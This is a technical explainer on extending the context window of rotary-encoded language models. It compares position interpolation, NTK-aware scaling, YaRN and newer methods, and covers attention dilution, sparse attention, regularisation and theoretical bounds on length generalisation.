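*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) introduced position interpolation, which divides every position by s. With s = 2, token 8,000 gets position 4,000 and token 4,001 gets position 2,000.5. No pair turns further than it did in training, but each pair also turns only half as far from one token to the next. In pair 0, neighbouring tokens differ by 29° instead of 57°. With s = 16 they would differ by less than 4°, which makes it harder for the model to tell which of two nearby tokens came first.

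NTK-aware scaling raises the rotary base instead. A pseudonymous Reddit user, bloc97, proposed it in 2023 and named it after the neural tangent kernel, a theory that predicts that networks have trouble learning fine detail without high-frequency inputs. The new base has to slow the slowest pair by exactly s. That pair has the exponent (d − 2)/d, so the condition is

new base^((d−2)/d) = s · base^((d−2)/d)

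which gives

new base = base · s^(d/(d−2))

For Llama 2 and s = 2, the new base is about 20,221. Pair 0 rotates at its original speed under any base, and the slowdown increases gradually from pair 0 to pair 63.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) adjusts each pair's speed according to how many turns the pair completes within the training length. Pairs with more than 32 turns keep their speed, and pairs with less than one turn slow down by the full factor s. For pairs in between, the method blends the original and slowed speeds in proportion to the number of turns. In Llama 2 with s = 2, this leaves pairs 0 to 20 unchanged, blends pairs 21 to 45, and halves the speed of the 18 slowest. Peng and colleagues found that thresholds of 1 and 32 work well for the Llama family.

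The following table shows the share of its original speed that each pair keeps when s = 2.

| Pair | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 46 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

YaRN also divides all the attention scores by a "temperature" t before the softmax, where

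√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

For s = 2 this multiplies the scores by 1.14, and for s = 16 by 1.63. Larger scores make the softmax more selective, which counteracts attention's tendency to spread out as more tokens compete for it (see the next section). Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to the values that gave the lowest perplexity in four LLaMA models, rather than deriving it from theory.

The comparison used ten long mathematical documents and the original LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, trained at a length of 2,048 tokens. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 4.05 at that length. Each cell below gives the perplexity at 2,048 tokens, followed by the perplexity at the full extended length.

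| Scale factor (extended length) | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (4,096) | 4.36 / 3.90 | 4.08 / 5.97 | 4.07 / 3.67 |
| 4 (8,192) | 7.09 / 6.18 | 4.27 / over 10 | 4.19 / 3.65 |
| 8 (16,384) | over 10 / over 10 | 4.64 / over 10 | 4.37 / 3.33 |
| 16 (32,768) | over 100 / over 100 | 5.23 / over 10 | 4.61 / 3.45 |
| 16, after 400 steps of fine-tuning | 5.70 / 3.57 | 4.39 / 8.49 | 4.19 / 2.77 |

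The first number in each cell measures the loss of local precision, since an input of 2,048 tokens needed no stretching. Without fine-tuning, position interpolation is usable at a factor of 2 and useless at 8. NTK-aware scaling damages short inputs much less, but it fails before it reaches the length it was set for. As the table of speeds shows, pair 46 keeps 60% of its speed when it would have to drop to 50% to stay within familiar angles. Users therefore have to set a higher factor than the extension they want. At 4,096 tokens, for example, perplexity was 3.84 with s = 4 and 5.97 with s = 2.

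Of the three methods, only YaRN kept perplexity low at 16 times the training length without fine-tuning, and it needed the temperature to do so. With the same rotation speeds but no temperature, perplexity was over 10 at 32,768 tokens. After fine-tuning, the temperature only lowered perplexity from 2.81 to 2.77.

When the context length is only doubled, the choice of method hardly matters after a little fine-tuning. On Llama 2 at 8,192 tokens, position interpolation scored 3.65 and YaRN 3.49 without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they scored 3.34 and 3.35, although YaRN was trained for only 400 steps and position interpolation for 1,000.

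It is less clear how far position interpolation can extend a model's context with fine-tuning. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a survey, reports that the method extended LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with a few hundred training steps. Peng and colleagues put the practical limit at a factor of about 8, after which the output degrades even with fine-tuning. The original paper on position interpolation concluded that extended models keep their ability on short inputs "relatively well", but Peng and colleagues found otherwise at a factor of 16. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 35.7% and the interpolated one 25.9%. YaRN's rotation speeds without the temperature scored 32.7%. Peng and colleagues describe the full YaRN method as having "no downsides",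 but it scored 30.0%, nearly six points below the original model.

With fine-tuning, YaRN extended Llama 2's context much further. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned at s = 16 on 64K-token segments had a perplexity of 2.42 at 65,536 tokens and over 10 at 131,072. Another 200 steps at s = 32, still on 64K segments, lowered the perplexity at 131,072 tokens to 2.37. On inputs of up to 128K tokens, that model also found a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text 99.4% of the time. The model therefore extrapolated to twice the length of its fine-tuning text, but only because the encoding already covered that length.

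A fixed scale factor affects every input, including those that would have fitted without it. The usual solution is to recompute the factor from the current input length, so that s stays at 1 until the input exceeds the training length. This is called Dynamic NTK when applied to NTK-aware scaling. A fixed factor can lower scores considerably, even in a recent model. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports RULER scores for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at its native context window of 256K tokens: 74.71% unmodified, 62.20% with YaRN set for longer inputs, and 74.91% with Dynamic NTK.

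### How the rotary base limits the length

Developers can also pick a much larger base and fine-tune the model with it. Code Llama, which a later section covers, is a well-known example. Liu and colleagues proposed a formula for how far this can go. If a developer raises the base to β and fine-tunes at the original training length, the longest usable input is about

2π · β^(critical dimension / d)

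This is the new period of the first pair that did not complete a turn in pre-training, which in Llama 2 is pair 46. This pair sets the limit because a larger base slows the later pairs even more, so pair 46 is the first to reach angles not seen in pre-training. For β = 1,000,000 the formula gives about 129,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched measured limits for a range of bases. Models they fine-tuned on only 4K tokens, with bases above 600,000, kept a stable perplexity past 100,000 tokens, slightly further than the 89,000 the formula gives for a base of 600,000.

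The formula also fits the results for NTK-aware scaling in the table above, although Liu and colleagues state it for fine-tuned models and the models in the table were not fine-tuned. For the original LLaMA, it predicts a limit of about 3,600 tokens with a factor of 2, 5,700 with a factor of 4 and 8,900 with a factor of 8. With a factor of 4, the measured perplexity was 3.84 at 4,096 tokens and over 10 at 8,192. With a factor of 8, it was 4.24 at 8,192 tokens and over 10 at 16,384. In each case, the breakdown came between the two tested lengths on either side of the predicted limit.

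More surprisingly, Liu and colleagues also found that lowering the base helps. In their experiments on Llama 2, the standard base of 10,000 was the worst for extrapolation after fine-tuning. A smaller base makes the slow pairs rotate faster, so they cover more of the circle in training. At a base of 2,608, every pair in Llama 2 covers at least about a quarter turn within 4,096 tokens, at 1,304 about half a turn, and at 652 about a full turn. Liu and colleagues saw the improvement accelerate at these same bases. With a base of 500, no angle on a longer input is new, so there is no definite limit. After fine-tuning at 16K, the model with a base of 500 had a perplexity of 9.49 at 128K tokens and 51.28 at a million. The model with a base of 1,000,000 had a lower perplexity at 128K, 7.07, but reached 4,914.81 at a million.

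A low base makes perplexity rise gently, but the model may still be unable to use distant text. Suppose a key matches a query perfectly, so that φₙ is zero in every pair, and all pairs have equal lengths. The score is then proportional to the sum of cos(distance · θₙ) over all pairs. For an unrelated key, the angles φₙ are scattered and the expected sum is about zero, so the matching key stands out only while its sum is clearly positive. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair has turned by only 9° at a distance of 1,425 tokens and still adds almost its maximum to the sum. With a base of 500, it has turned halfway round at that distance, so a match in that pair lowers the score. At greater distances the cosines largely cancel out, and a function definition that the model needs scores no better than an irrelevant line.

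Perplexity can stay low because nearby text is enough to predict most tokens, and because rotation angles seen in training keep the attention scores of distant tokens from becoming extreme. Liu and colleagues' evidence for small bases is perplexity and next-token accuracy, which would not reveal that a model can no longer retrieve distant information.

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) uses this reasoning to derive a lower limit on the base. At every distance up to the desired length, a key similar to the query must have an expected score at least as high as that of an arbitrary key. The smallest base that meets this condition increases with the length. The limit is not strict, because stacked layers can pass information farther than a single layer can, but in the paper's experiments it was close to the lengths that models could use in practice. A base of 500 may therefore remove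 the unfamiliar angles and still be far too small for retrieval.

Training a model from scratch with a higher base does not seem to harm its performance on short inputs. Karypis and colleagues trained models of 217 million parameters at a length of 2,048 tokens, with three random seeds for each base. The average loss within that length was 2.9115 for a base of 2,048, 2.9046 for 10,000 and 2.9008 for 500,000.

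*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) tested seven bases on small artificial languages and concluded that the best base depends on the task. Rotary encoding usually helped models recognise strings by their last symbol. But when models had to recognise strings by their first symbol, those with no positional encoding were perfect up to an average length of 470.5, compared with 146.9 to 402.9 for rotary models, depending on the base.

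### Does a stretched model find distant text?

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, also question YaRN without fine-tuning. They compared a model stretched by YaRN with one given only the last part of the input, cropped to the training length. Both kept perplexity steady on inputs up to twice the training length, but neither retrieved facts from further back.

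Their explanation is that heads match content using the slow pairs, which every method has to slow down further. In a small Qwen2.5 model, YaRN hardly affected a head that attends by position, but in a head that attends by content, it shifted attention between the tokens around a hidden fact. Gelberg and colleagues call this failure inevitable for any method that only rescales speeds. They show that the scores must change, but not that retrieval must fail. Under position interpolation, for example, two tokens 8,000 places apart have exactly the angles that tokens 4,000 places apart had in training.

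Other measurements are also more favorable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, YaRN without fine-tuning made retrieval almost perfect at twice the training length. Tang and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 128K tokens, four times its native window. It scored 3.00% on RULER without modification and 56.92% with YaRN. If the model could use only the last 32K tokens, we would expect it to find roughly a quarter of the hidden facts. YaRN can therefore help more than cropping the input would, but how much more depends heavily on the model and the test.

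Jet-Long, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, also needs no fine-tuning, but it treats near and distant tokens differently. Tokens within 2,048 places of each other keep their exact relative positions. For tokens further apart, the method divides both positions by a whole number G and rounds down, where

G = ⌈input length / native window⌉

With Llama 2 and 8,192 tokens, G would be 2, so distant tokens would share position numbers in pairs. Their relative positions would all be whole numbers below 4,096, which the model was trained on. Within the native window, G is 1 and nothing changes. In longer inputs, however, rotation no longer distinguishes two distant tokens with the same position number, although each keeps its own key and value.

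On Qwen3 at 128K, Jet-Long scored 68.88% and Dynamic NTK scored 63.62%. The advantage was larger on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 16 times its native window, where Jet-Long scored 43.85%, YaRN 12.21% and the unmodified model 0%. Jet-Long takes more computation, and it processed long prompts at 83–88% of the speed of a standard fast implementation.

When Tang and colleagues reduced the protected window of exact nearby positions from 2,048 tokens to zero, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model at 64K fell from 83.24% to 4.91%. A window of 256 tokens restored the score to 83.51%. Local precision is evidently essential even in a test of distant retrieval.

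The largest Jet-Long test extended the context window of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 256K to a million tokens. At a million tokens, Jet-Long scored 64.03%, YaRN 57.71% and the unmodified model 26.82%. At 512K, the unmodified model still scored 67.22%, only 7.5 points less than at 256K. So a rotary model does not always collapse soon after its native window, and a developer who tests only at twice that length may miss the collapse.

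Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, a method that removes the rotary encoding after pre-training. It works because a causal model can infer positions from the mask, as the previous section explained. They argue that rotary encoding helps mainly by speeding up learning. Without any encoding, attention starts out nearly uniform and develops positional patterns slowly, so a model trained this way from scratch ends up with worse perplexity. DroPE therefore uses rotary encoding for most of training, then removes it and continues training at the original length until the model has adapted.

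They trained models of half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens, removing the encoding for the last 2 billion. At the original length, the resulting model matched the perplexity of an ordinary rotary model. They then tested retrieval at twice the training length, without fine-tuning on longer text. The tests included a multi-key task, where the model has to find one fact among several similar ones, and a multi-query task, where it has to find several facts.

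| Method | Multi-key | Multi-query |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary, unmodified | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position interpolation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NTK-aware scaling | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| YaRN | 0.5% | 17.8% |
| No encoding from the start | 36.2% | 9.2% |
| DroPE | 41.6% | 28.0% |

DroPE is the best of these methods, but even at twice the training length it fails more often than it succeeds. It did better on SmolLM, an existing model with 360 million parameters, where it scored 74.92% on a simpler needle test, compared with 48.25% for YaRN. On a code completion task with long inputs, it scored 18.56 and YaRN scored 10.87. Gelberg and colleagues describe these results as "zero-shot", but DroPE required 30 to 120 billion tokens of further training for SmolLM and 20 billion for Llama 2. The comparison therefore favors DroPE, because YaRN changed no weights. DroPE also depends on the causal mask, so it can't help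 a fully bidirectional model.

### Training on positions beyond the text

If the problem is unfamiliar angles, a model could be trained on them without long texts. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) give the tokens of a short training text position numbers drawn at random from a much longer range and sorted into ascending order. Three neighbouring tokens might get positions 11, 19 and 42, which keeps their order but gives them the distances of a longer input. The range grows from epoch to epoch, and the encoding is YaRN throughout.

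Mehta and colleagues tested this on BABILong, using questions that require a model to combine three facts scattered through a long text. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which has a native window of 32K tokens, on about 4,000 examples of up to 8K tokens, and tested it at 128K.

| Method | Accuracy at 128K |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.7% |
| YaRN without fine-tuning | 21.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no YaRN | 63.0% |
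| Fine-tuning with YaRN | 67.2% |
| Randomized YaRN | 83.9% |

YaRN alone added little, which Mehta and colleagues take as evidence that training is necessary. But the original model scored only about 20% even on the shortest inputs, so its main problem was the task rather than the length. Ordinary fine-tuning on short examples accounts for most of the improvement at 128K, and at 64K it matched Randomized YaRN, with both scoring 90.2%. Randomized YaRN beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.5 points at 32K and by 20.9 points at 128K, which is four times the native window. We would expect the largest gain there if unfamiliar angles are the problem. On natural documents of 64K to 128K tokens, the gain over fine-tuning with YaRN was smaller, at 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 6.0 for Olmo 3.

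Developers of large models more often raise the rotary base and train on long texts. The result depends on more than the encoding, as Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues found in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026). They trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended each one in the same way, with a larger base and 10 billion tokens of training at 64K. The models differed in four design choices, all of which occur in well-known open models:

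- normalising queries and keys, which makes training more stable;
- letting several heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory;
- restricting some layers to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens;
- pre-training at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

On HELMET, a suite of long-input tasks that includes question answering and learning from examples, scores at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Most of the choices had small effects on their own, but the effects compounded. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model where every head had its own keys and values, and by 9 points on average in models whose heads shared them. The number of these choices in a model predicted its score better than any other single measure Bertsch and colleagues tried, and explained about two thirds of the variation in scores.

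Longer training did not remove the differences. After 50 billion tokens of long-text training, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. A developer would not have noticed the problem beforehand, because all the models scored nearly the same on short inputs, and those scores predicted little about their long-input scores.

Bertsch and colleagues also extended three of the models with YaRN, in two stages of 5 billion tokens each, at 32K and 64K. All three did worse than with the larger base, probably because they had half as much training at 64K, but their ranking was the same. Differences between two extended models may therefore be due to the design of their attention layers as much as to the method used to stretch the encoding.

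## What else fails when the input grows?

Stretching a rotary encoding keeps the angles within the range seen in training, but a longer input still causes attention dilution. The attention weights for each query add up to one, so every extra token reduces the share left for the rest.

Suppose that one key is relevant to a query and scores 10 higher than all the others, which score the same. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the relevant key counts e¹⁰ times as much as any other, or about 22,000 times. Among n keys, its weight is

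e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

That is 84% among 4,096 keys, 40% among 32,768 and 14% among 131,072. In the last case, 86% of the output is an average of irrelevant values. To keep a weight of w, the relevant key needs a lead of

ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

so the lead must grow with the logarithm of the length. Each doubling adds about 0.7. A weight of 84% among 131,072 keys would take a lead of about 13.5.

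Real inputs are usually harder because some of the other keys are near matches. In source code, these might belong to functions with similar names. If one key in a thousand scores only 3 below the relevant one, the relevant key gets 72% of the attention weight among 4,096 keys and 7% among 131,072.

A model cannot increase the lead without limit, because the size of its queries and keys bounds the attention scores. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, when scores are bounded, the largest attention weight approaches zero as the input grows.

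One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. If the factor is ln n, the relevant key's lead of m over the other keys becomes m · ln n, so it gets nᵐ times the weight of any other key. As n grows, its weight approaches 1 if m is greater than 1, and 0 if m is less than 1. YaRN's temperature is a gentler version of this scaling.

Another remedy is to let each query attend to fewer tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with entmax, a function that gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score far enough below the best. At 256 times the training length, a version that also scales the scores was 96.4% accurate on a synthetic recall task, compared with 80.2% for softmax. But none of the methods in the paper could sort sequences more than four times the training length.

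### Separating dilution from unfamiliar angles

Hu and colleagues designed their experiments with small models trained at 8K to separate the causes of failure. They trained each model on about 30 billion tokens, varying either the positional encoding or the design of the attention layers. They then tested the models at up to 512K on three tasks from RULER: a single-needle task with one hidden fact, the multi-key task from the previous section, and variable tracking, in which the model must follow a chain of variable assignments.

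To remove the problem of unfamiliar angles, they used an encoding called HoPE, short for "high-frequency rotary position encoding". Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *HoPE*, proposed keeping the rotation only in pairs that complete a full turn within the training length. The slower pairs do not rotate at all. If pair a is the first of these, the score is

Σₙ₍ₙ<ₐ₎ |qₙ| |kₙ| cos(φₙ + (i − j)θₙ) + Σₙ₍ₙ≥ₐ₎ |qₙ| |kₙ| cos(φₙ)

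In Llama 2, pairs 0 to 45 would keep rotating, and the other 18 would compare content the same way at any distance. Hu and colleagues were stricter and kept only rotations with a period of at most 4,096 tokens, half their training length.

Chen and colleagues based HoPE on measurements of small models trained at 512 tokens. The dimension pairs that completed between half a turn and a full turn during training most influenced how attention varied with position. On longer inputs, these pairs produced scores in the first layer unlike those in training, which then disrupted the later layers. Removing the slow rotations did not seem to harm performance on short inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with HoPE averaged 26.42 on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 24.23 for one with ordinary rotary encoding.

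At 16K, full attention with ordinary rotary encoding scored 0% on both the single-needle and multi-key needle tasks. YaRN raised these scores to 99% and 93%, but variable tracking reached only 21%, half its score at 8K. Full attention with HoPE scored 99% and 92% on the same two needle tasks at 16K without any adjustment, but only 1% and 0% at 64K, even though none of the rotary angles were new.

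Dilution explains much of this second collapse. Hu and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out. The average rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1,180 tokens instead of 85. That is a fourteenfold increase for an input eight times longer.

They then multiplied the queries at positions past 8,192 by

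1 + 0.1 · ln(position / 8,192)

For a key with a lead of 10, this adds exactly ln(position / 8,192) to the lead, which is the increase the longer input requires. For keys with a smaller lead, the increase is too small. The table below shows the HoPE model's scores with full attention before and after this change.

| Task | Queries | 16K (%) | 32K (%) | 64K (%) | 128K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
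| Single needle | Unscaled | 99 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| Single needle | Scaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Multi-key | Unscaled | 92 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-key | Scaled | 98 | 97 | 83 | 48 |
| Variable tracking | Unscaled | 17 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Variable tracking | Scaled | 19 | 18 | 21 | 6 |

This is strong evidence for dilution, because the scaling changed no weights. The model could already recognise the needle at 128K, but the match was too weak to stand out among so many tokens. Scaling hardly helped variable tracking, which had fallen from 54% at 8K to 17% at 16K and never rose back above 21%.

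### Choosing the right chunk

If each query attends to a fixed number of tokens, the number of competitors stops growing. Many sparse designs divide the input into chunks, score every chunk for each query, and attend only to the tokens in the best ones. Hu and colleagues compared three such designs:

- HiLS (hierarchical landmark sparse attention) selects 32 chunks of 63 tokens and also attends to a local window of 512 tokens.
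- NSA (native sparse attention) selects about 2,000 tokens and combines them with compressed summaries of the chunks and a local window.
- DashAttention uses entmax to select chunks, so it can select more of them as the input grows.

Such a design has to pick the right chunks without comparing the query to every token. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which introduced HiLS, explains why this is difficult. Ideally, the model would rank chunks by the total attention they would get under full attention, which is the sum of the exponentiated scores of their tokens. Many designs instead represent each chunk by the average of its keys, which gives only the average score.

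Suppose one chunk of 64 tokens contains a function's name, which scores 10, and 63 tokens that score 0. In another chunk, every token scores 1. Under full attention, the first chunk would get about 127 times as much attention as the second. But its average score is only 0.16, so a model that ranks chunks by average score would rank the second one higher.

HiLS adds a landmark token to the end of each chunk. The landmark's query determines how much each key contributes to the chunk's summary, so one important key can dominate it. The chunk's score also includes a correction for how evenly these contributions are spread. The model uses the chunk scores as part of the attention weights, so training can improve them directly. Hu, Wei and colleagues argue that earlier designs discard the scores after selecting the chunks, so prediction errors cannot correct the ranking directly.

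Results at longer lengths depended on both the attention design and the encoding. The following table shows each model's average score over the three tasks.

| Model | 8K (%) | 16K (%) | 32K (%) | 128K (%) | 512K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, HoPE | 84 | 69 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 57 | 34 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NSA, HoPE | 60 | 29 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| HiLS, HoPE | 88 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 81 |
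| HiLS, T5 bias | 92 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 63 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 89 | 67 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| HiLS, rotary | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. At 512K, HiLS with the T5 bias still scored 96% on the single-needle task but only 27% on variable tracking. With HoPE, it scored 99% and 52%, respectively.

Preventing dilution is not enough to keep retrieval working on longer inputs. Between 8K and 64K, the entropy of NSA's attention changed by only 0.31, compared with 0.20 for HiLS with HoPE and 2.64 for full attention. NSA's retrieval still collapsed because it ranked the evidence badly. In the multi-key task, Hu and colleagues counted how often a chunk with the required evidence ranked first in at least one layer. For NSA, this fell from 32% at 8K to 5.5% at 64K, while for HiLS with HoPE it rose from 91% to 95.5%.

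NSA already ranked chunks poorly at 8K tokens, and longer inputs exposed this weakness. With 63-token chunks, there are about 130 candidates at 8K and more than 8,000 at 512K. A selector that places the right chunk in the top 32 of 130 may fail to do so when there are 60 times as many candidates.

The study tested small models on synthetic tasks, and 5% of the training samples contained RULER-style retrieval tasks. Hu and colleagues also gave the models the correct earlier tokens of each answer when scoring the next one, which made the task easier than writing the whole answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence about possible causes of failure than about how a large model would perform on real documents. Three of the four authors had also helped to design HiLS.

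There is some evidence at a larger scale from Hu, Wei and colleagues, who converted an existing 7-billion-parameter model to HiLS with 50 billion tokens of further training. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, the converted model did better than the same model extended with YaRN. It also kept its performance on short inputs.

### Overfitting to the training length

The HiLS version with NoPE also failed, even though it has no rotary angles and attends to a fixed number of tokens. Hu and colleagues suspected that it had learned a way to represent absolute positions that worked only within its 8K training length. They tested this with probes, small networks trained to predict a token's position from its vector inside the model. The easier the prediction, the more information the vector contains about absolute position.

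At the end of training, the probes reduced the average error by 47% for NoPE, compared with always guessing the same position, but by only 15% for HoPE. The NoPE model's vectors gained positional information during training, while its retrieval on long inputs got worse. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average retrieval score rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K. Probes fitted at up to 8K worked up to about 16K and then got worse, much like the model's retrieval.

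This is consistent with positional overfitting but does not prove it, because Hu and colleagues did not remove the positional information to check whether retrieval recovered. Among the NoPE, T5 and HoPE versions of HiLS, those with more positional information had less stable entropy and ranked evidence worse, but three models are too few to establish a general relationship.

In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in other models. They trained 400-million-parameter transformers at 2K tokens and tracked their RULER scores at 4K to 8K. With weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's weights towards zero, the scores peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 of 80,000 steps. Without it, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, but the scores then fell by almost half. A developer who monitors performance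 only at the training length would miss this decline.

Dropout, which sets some values to zero at random during training, reduced the decline when Vasylenko and colleagues changed where it acts. Standard implementations apply it before normalisation, the step that rescales each vector to a standard size. Dropout enlarges the values it keeps to make up for those it removes. This makes the vector larger, so normalisation shrinks it more than it will when the finished model runs without dropout. The average input to the next layer is smaller in training by a factor of

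1 / √(1 + κp / (1 − p))

where p is the share of values that dropout removes, and κ is the mean square of the part of the vector it acts on, divided by that of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the average is about 9% too small. Applying dropout after normalisation corrects the average but still makes the inputs more variable than in use. Vasylenko and colleagues' own variant, VPAD, corrects most of this as well.

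They tested the methods on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, using a checkpoint with a training length of 4K. They restricted its rotary layers to a 4K sliding window, which prevents unfamiliar rotation angles, and left its NoPE layers unchanged. They then trained the model on another billion tokens at the same length.

| Further training | Needle test, 8K | Needle test, 256K | All of RULER, 4K | All of RULER, 8K | All of RULER, 32K |
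|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

A perfect needle score at 64 times the training length is remarkable after so little training, but the best model lost almost two thirds of its average RULER score between 4K and 32K. Dropout also lowered the RULER score at 4K.

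Dropout and scaled attention seem to address different problems. On a HELMET task that requires learning from many examples, a version of the model trained at 8K with VPAD scored 68.0 at 512K. Adding length-dependent attention scaling raised the score to 76.2. The original model, trained on inputs of up to 64K, scored 57.4 at 512K with YaRN.

### Which tasks can generalise to longer inputs?

Even with suitable attention and regularisation, some tasks may have no solution that a transformer can learn from short examples and apply to long ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to predict which tasks these are. It uses RASP-L, a restricted programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L programs cannot contain loops, and the only things they can do with positions are compare them or move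 one step forward or back. They cannot, for example, calculate the middle of the input.

One conjecture is that a causal transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must express the solution, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

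Copying a sequence without repeated tokens meets the conditions. To continue a copy of `a c d b` after `c`, the model finds the earlier `c` and outputs the token after it. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. Copying `a b a a b` does not meet the conditions, because a search for `a` finds three matches and the model has to work out which one it has reached. The models failed to copy longer sequences made of only two different tokens.

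The format of a task can also affect how well models handle longer inputs. Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even, normally requires a loop, and the models did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues made each step simple by marking the positions in the input and having the model write down the running result. Most models trained on more than 35 digits then solved inputs of 50 digits perfectly.

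RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that it can't express a task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* replaces it with C-RASP, a language based on counting, and proves a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each length n, this learner fits all inputs of length up to n/2 while keeping the model as simple as possible, by a measure that penalises attention between distant positions. If C-RASP can express the task, then once n is large enough, the learner is correct on all inputs of length up to n. The guarantee covers causal models with absolute encodings or NoPE, but not rotary encoding.

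Deciding whether a string has more `a`s than `b`s still works as the input grows, since a program can count both and compare. One task that fails is deciding whether the last letter other than `e` is `b`, because counts do not show which letter came last. Finding a variable's current value in a long list of assignments is similar because only the latest assignment matters.

The framework also explains why copying arbitrary strings fails. For any task with the guarantee, the second half of a 2N-token input can depend on only about C · log N bits of information from the first half, where C is a constant. Copying N arbitrary binary digits requires all N bits.

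The predictions held in experiments on 17 artificial languages. Models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to 101–150 symbols on the 13 languages that C-RASP can express, and failed on the other four.

The guarantee does not specify how long the training inputs must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derive limits for models with one or two layers. For any long input, they construct a short one on which the trained model and the correct solution both behave almost as they do on the long one. If the two agree on every short input, they must then also nearly agree on the long one. For a one-layer model, a sufficient length is of the order of the larger of

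2^(p/γ) and L² Δ⁷ |Σ|⁶ τ² / ε²

where p is the numerical precision in bits, γ is the smallest gap between attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. Δ is the period of the positional encoding, τ is the range over which the model can use relative positions, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, and ε is the permitted error. Halving the error quadruples the second term. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, |Σ|⁶ alone is 10³⁰, so the formula is useful for showing which tasks need longer training inputs, but not for choosing a training length.

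One task with such a limit is predicting the next token from what followed earlier occurrences of the last k tokens. This generalizes the search that works for copying, and is useful for code, where single tokens recur constantly. But no such limit can exist if long inputs contain tokens that never occur in short ones, because training on short inputs then teaches the model nothing about those tokens, whatever its architecture.

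The theory is less encouraging for deeper models. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program of a given size, even with only two layers. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a sufficient length exists, but it can be exponential in the size of the program. These are worst cases, and models generalised on many of the tasks above after training on inputs of a few dozen tokens. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still describes C-RASP as the most predictive framework available, but notes that the lack of a computable bound on training length leads to paradoxes.

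Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask whether it is better to train on more examples or longer ones. Their limit on the error for long inputs is proportional to

1 / (N · P)

where N is the number of training strings and P is a lower bound on the chance that a random training string is informative enough. For strings of length K from an alphabet of s symbols, P is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with a chance of 1/s. The threshold C depends on the models and the alphabet.

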